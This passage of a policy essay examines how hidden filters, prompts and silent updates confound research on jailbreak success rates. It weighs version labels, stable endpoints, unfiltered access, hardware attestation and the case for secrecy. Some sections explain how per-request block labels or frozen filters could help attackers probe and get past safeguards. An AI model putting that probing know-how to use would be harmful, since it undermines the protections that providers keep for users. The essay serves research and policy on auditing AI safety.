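Each alert lists one of four problem types, such as "potentially_unintended_destructive_activity". It also has a field for the reason, which contains a "customer-safe" description based on the type. OpenAI leaves this field blank for customers whose data it does not retain. A researcher learns roughly what problem was suspected, but not which action triggered the alert.

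### Change notices and version numbers

Kirgis and colleagues consider openness about model updates necessary for reliable audits. Cai and colleagues ask providers to state exact model versions, including any quantization. Both requests mainly concern the model, but similar disclosure about filters, added prompts and serving code would help at least as much.

A useful notice would state when the change happened, which part of the service changed, which models and interfaces were affected, and what effect to expect. OpenAI's entry about the image fault comes close. Programs should also be able to read such notices. OpenAI already includes an optional shutdown date in the list of models that a program can request from its API. A similar field for the latest filter change would let a script check, before and after each session, whether the filter had changed.

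Notices of updates would solve the problem of a filter changing between Monday, when a researcher tests plain requests, and Thursday, when the researcher tests attacks. They would not help much during a gradual rollout, when two requests sent in the same minute can reach different versions. In that case, each response needs a label identifying the version that produced it.

The closest existing disclosure is the system fingerprint, a backend identifier that OpenAI has deprecated. Microsoft tells customers to monitor it for backend changes that could make repeated requests give different results. xAI's API includes a fingerprint in every response, and it changes whenever xAI updates the model, server settings or infrastructure, according to Glama's *System Fingerprint*, a third-party summary.

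A new fingerprint value shows that the provider has reported a different configuration but not what changed, as the developer Vincent Schmalbach points out. It is also unclear whether a filter on a separate server counts as part of the backend.

It would be more useful if providers gave each component its own version number. A response might carry the label "weights 3, prompt 12, filter 47, serving 8". If the refusal rate jumps on the day the filter number goes from 47 to 48 and the others stay the same, a researcher has good evidence that the filter change caused it, though she still knows nothing about the filter's rules.

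The provider would have to choose the label carefully. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the provider used an ordinary hash of the hidden prompt, someone could guess the wording, hash the guess and check for a match. A simple counter avoids this. The provider should also count changes to the prompt's template rather than the finished text, because the date in the finished text would otherwise produce a new version every day.

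### Stable endpoints and faithful endpoints

Even if a provider discloses changes through version numbers, a change can still interrupt an experiment. To prevent this, a provider could offer researchers an endpoint that keeps the weights, added prompt, filters and serving code constant for a stated period, such as three months. Researchers could then compare results over weeks without constantly rerunning the baseline. Google already does part of this by promising not to update its configurable filters for released models on its cloud platform.

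Kirgis and colleagues want endpoints that reproduce the chat product as closely as possible. They had to paste messages into ChatGPT by hand, which limited them to 28 conversations there, and the API aliases proved a poor substitute. They also could not automate large-scale tests of how ChatGPT routes sensitive conversations. A faithful endpoint would have to include the router that does this, along with the product's hidden prompts and filters.

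OpenAI would need separate endpoints to give researchers both a current copy of ChatGPT and a stable system to test. The copy has to change whenever ChatGPT changes, while the stable endpoint gradually becomes less representative of the current product. Research on how chatbots affect their users needs the copy, but a comparison of two attacks would usually be better on the stable endpoint. Both would still need version numbers.

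### Access with the safeguards switched off

The most direct way to separate a model's behavior from the effects of its filters is to test the model without them. In the earlier example of two services with the same attack success rate, the researcher could not know how Service A's model would have answered the 800 blocked requests. With the filter off, she could send those requests and see how the model responds.

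The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give some independent evaluators access to the versions of their most capable models that have the fewest safety measures. For their own reasons, companies also offer such access to selected customers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 for general use on 9 November 2026. It offers Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. A verified organisation could send identical prompts to both models and see how much the restrictions on Fable change the results.

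OpenAI's comparable programmes have two tiers for cybersecurity. One gives approved defenders access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other gives access to specially trained models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. Comparing these two models would not isolate the effect of the filters, because the models' weights also differ.

These routes mainly serve people who work in cybersecurity or biology, rather than those who study the models themselves. OpenAI directs security professionals and biological researchers to its Trusted Access programmes. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free API credits for work on safety and alignment, but the company said in 2025 that it could not offer nonpublic or experimental models through the programme. The credits could help pay for a researcher's queries to Fable, but the programme would not help them find out whether the model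 refuses because of its training or its classifiers.

A provider that does not want to release dangerous answers could run the test itself. The researcher would submit her blocked requests, and the provider would run them without the filter and return only the number of harmful answers. She would have to trust the provider to judge and count the answers correctly, but she would know much more than she does now.

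### Access to retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving weights is cheap, but according to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A model needs processors ready to answer requests even if only a few people use it.

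Anthropic has kept some models available after retiring them. It still offers Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, on the API by request, though it describes such steps as exploratory. When it retired Opus 4.1 in August, it invited researchers to apply for continued access through the External Researcher Access Program. Such access is probably the most useful measure of its kind so far, because it lets outsiders repeat published experiments on the same weights. However, the filters and serving code may still differ, and Anthropic has not promised continued access for every model.

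Providers could reduce the cost of access to old models by offering it only at certain times. If a company loaded a retired model for one week every three months, it would need the processors for four weeks a year, or about 8% of the time. A team whose reviewers asked for another experiment would have to wait, but usually no longer than a journal takes to review a paper.

Companies can also revise their promises. In an older version of its deprecation page, Anthropic promised six months' notice before retiring a model; it now promises 60 days. In October 2026, a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company was shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "without required notice". OpenAI's policy of six months' notice gave customers a standard to hold the company to, although it did not keep the models online.

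### Attestation by secure hardware

All the measures so far require researchers to trust the provider. Attestation, which Cai and his co-authors recommend, replaces part of that trust with a record, signed by the hardware, of which code and model it is running.

The method depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. Some recent processors from Intel and AMD have one, as do Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could build an API on them:

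1. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine and sets up an encrypted connection to the graphics processor.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the operating system's core files. One of these files contains a program that checks the rest of the disk, so the hashes indirectly cover the software that runs the model.
3. That software creates an encryption key inside the protected area. Users connect with this key, so the provider cannot read or alter the messages on the way.
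4. The software computes a hash of the model's weights and checks that a given model name always has the same one.
5. The hardware signs a report containing its measurements. Users check the signature and compare the measurements with those of the published code.

The provider has to publish the code that runs the model, because otherwise users could not tell what the measurements stand for, but it can keep the weights secret. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open-weight model and confirm that the service runs the original, whereas users of a closed model can confirm only that the weights behind a name have not changed. Even that check would have exposed the new weights that DeepSeek put behind its version-numbered names.

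Cai's team measured the cost by running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

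A commercial provider normally handles many requests at once, so the 3% loss is the most relevant figure. But the largest closed models run across many processors, and this test does not show how much performance would be lost by protecting the traffic between them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or relying on special hardware, but they are still far too slow for large language models.

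Attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected area. If a filter on another server blocks a request before it reaches the model, the researcher won't learn why she got no answer, even if the report on the model is accurate. In principle, a provider could run the filter and the hidden prompt inside the protected area too, and treat them like the weights, as secret files with fixed hashes. Users would also have to trust the company that made the processor. That is a reasonable trade-off for safety research, since a chipmaker such as Nvidia has less reason than an AI company to hide a change in a chatbot's behaviour.

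### The case for secrecy

Providers have good reasons not to reveal everything. When Anthropic apologised for secretly weakening Fable 5, it said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one.

A response that shows whether the filter or the model refused tells a researcher which layer she has measured, but it also tells an attacker which layer to work on, so it is hard to help one without helping the other. The label helps an attacker a little like a clicking dial helps a thief open a lock. If the lock has two dials with 100 positions each, a thief who learns only whether it has opened may need 10,000 attempts, but 200 are enough if each dial clicks in the right position.

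Cryptographers have long distrusted secrecy of this kind. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But a filter's classifier has no key, and nobody knows how to build one that withstands every attempt to fool it, so hiding how it works may protect it, at least for a while.

A frozen filter has a similar problem, because any method of getting past it keeps working until the provider updates it. OpenAI reserves the right to change its enforcement criteria as people's use of its models changes, and giving up that right for the sake of cleaner experiments would be irresponsible.

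These objections are strong against publishing a filter's rules or exact scores, but weak against publishing the date of an update. An attacker can discover a new filter by resending an old attack every day, much as a researcher does in a drift test. Withholding the date therefore keeps researchers uninformed while hiding little from attackers. A version number reveals no more than the date does.

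The case for labeling individual blocks is less clear-cut, but Anthropic and OpenAI already return many of these labels immediately and have other ways to discourage probing. Anthropic charges for some refusals partly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. That cost would not stop a determined attacker, but providers can also restrict accounts that send many suspicious requests.

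Providers that consider immediate labels too risky could delay them. A researcher might submit her request IDs after two months and learn which requests a filter had blocked. This would usually be early enough for her paper, and the provider might have replaced the filter by then. If it had not, the labels would still be of some use to an attacker.

Vetted access is the best answer to the problem of frozen filters, because the provider can keep the old filter away from the public. The provider could also run both the old and current filters on each request a researcher sends, report both results, and let only the current filter block anything. Researchers could then measure against a fixed filter without anyone getting past the newer protection. The main drawback is that companies choose who may examine them. Well-known institutions are likely to get access first, and a company could turn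 away its harshest critics. Having an outside body approve applicants would reduce that problem.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI requires a company to tell API customers whenever it changes a filter, a hidden prompt or its serving code.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its transparency chapter keep documentation of their models up to date for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build on the models. For the most capable models, the safety chapter also requires a risk report to the AI Office, but researchers do not receive the full report. A signatory has to update the report if it has reason to think that a change has seriously undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Loosening an important filter might require an update, but tightening one normally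 would not, although either change can ruin an experiment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report. The reporting duty applies to the model, so it might cover new weights behind an alias but probably not a new classifier in front of unchanged weights. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

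New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could therefore learn of an undisclosed change that caused such an incident, but only after the harm or danger had appeared. Developers would not have to report a routine update that made a published jailbreak rate obsolete.
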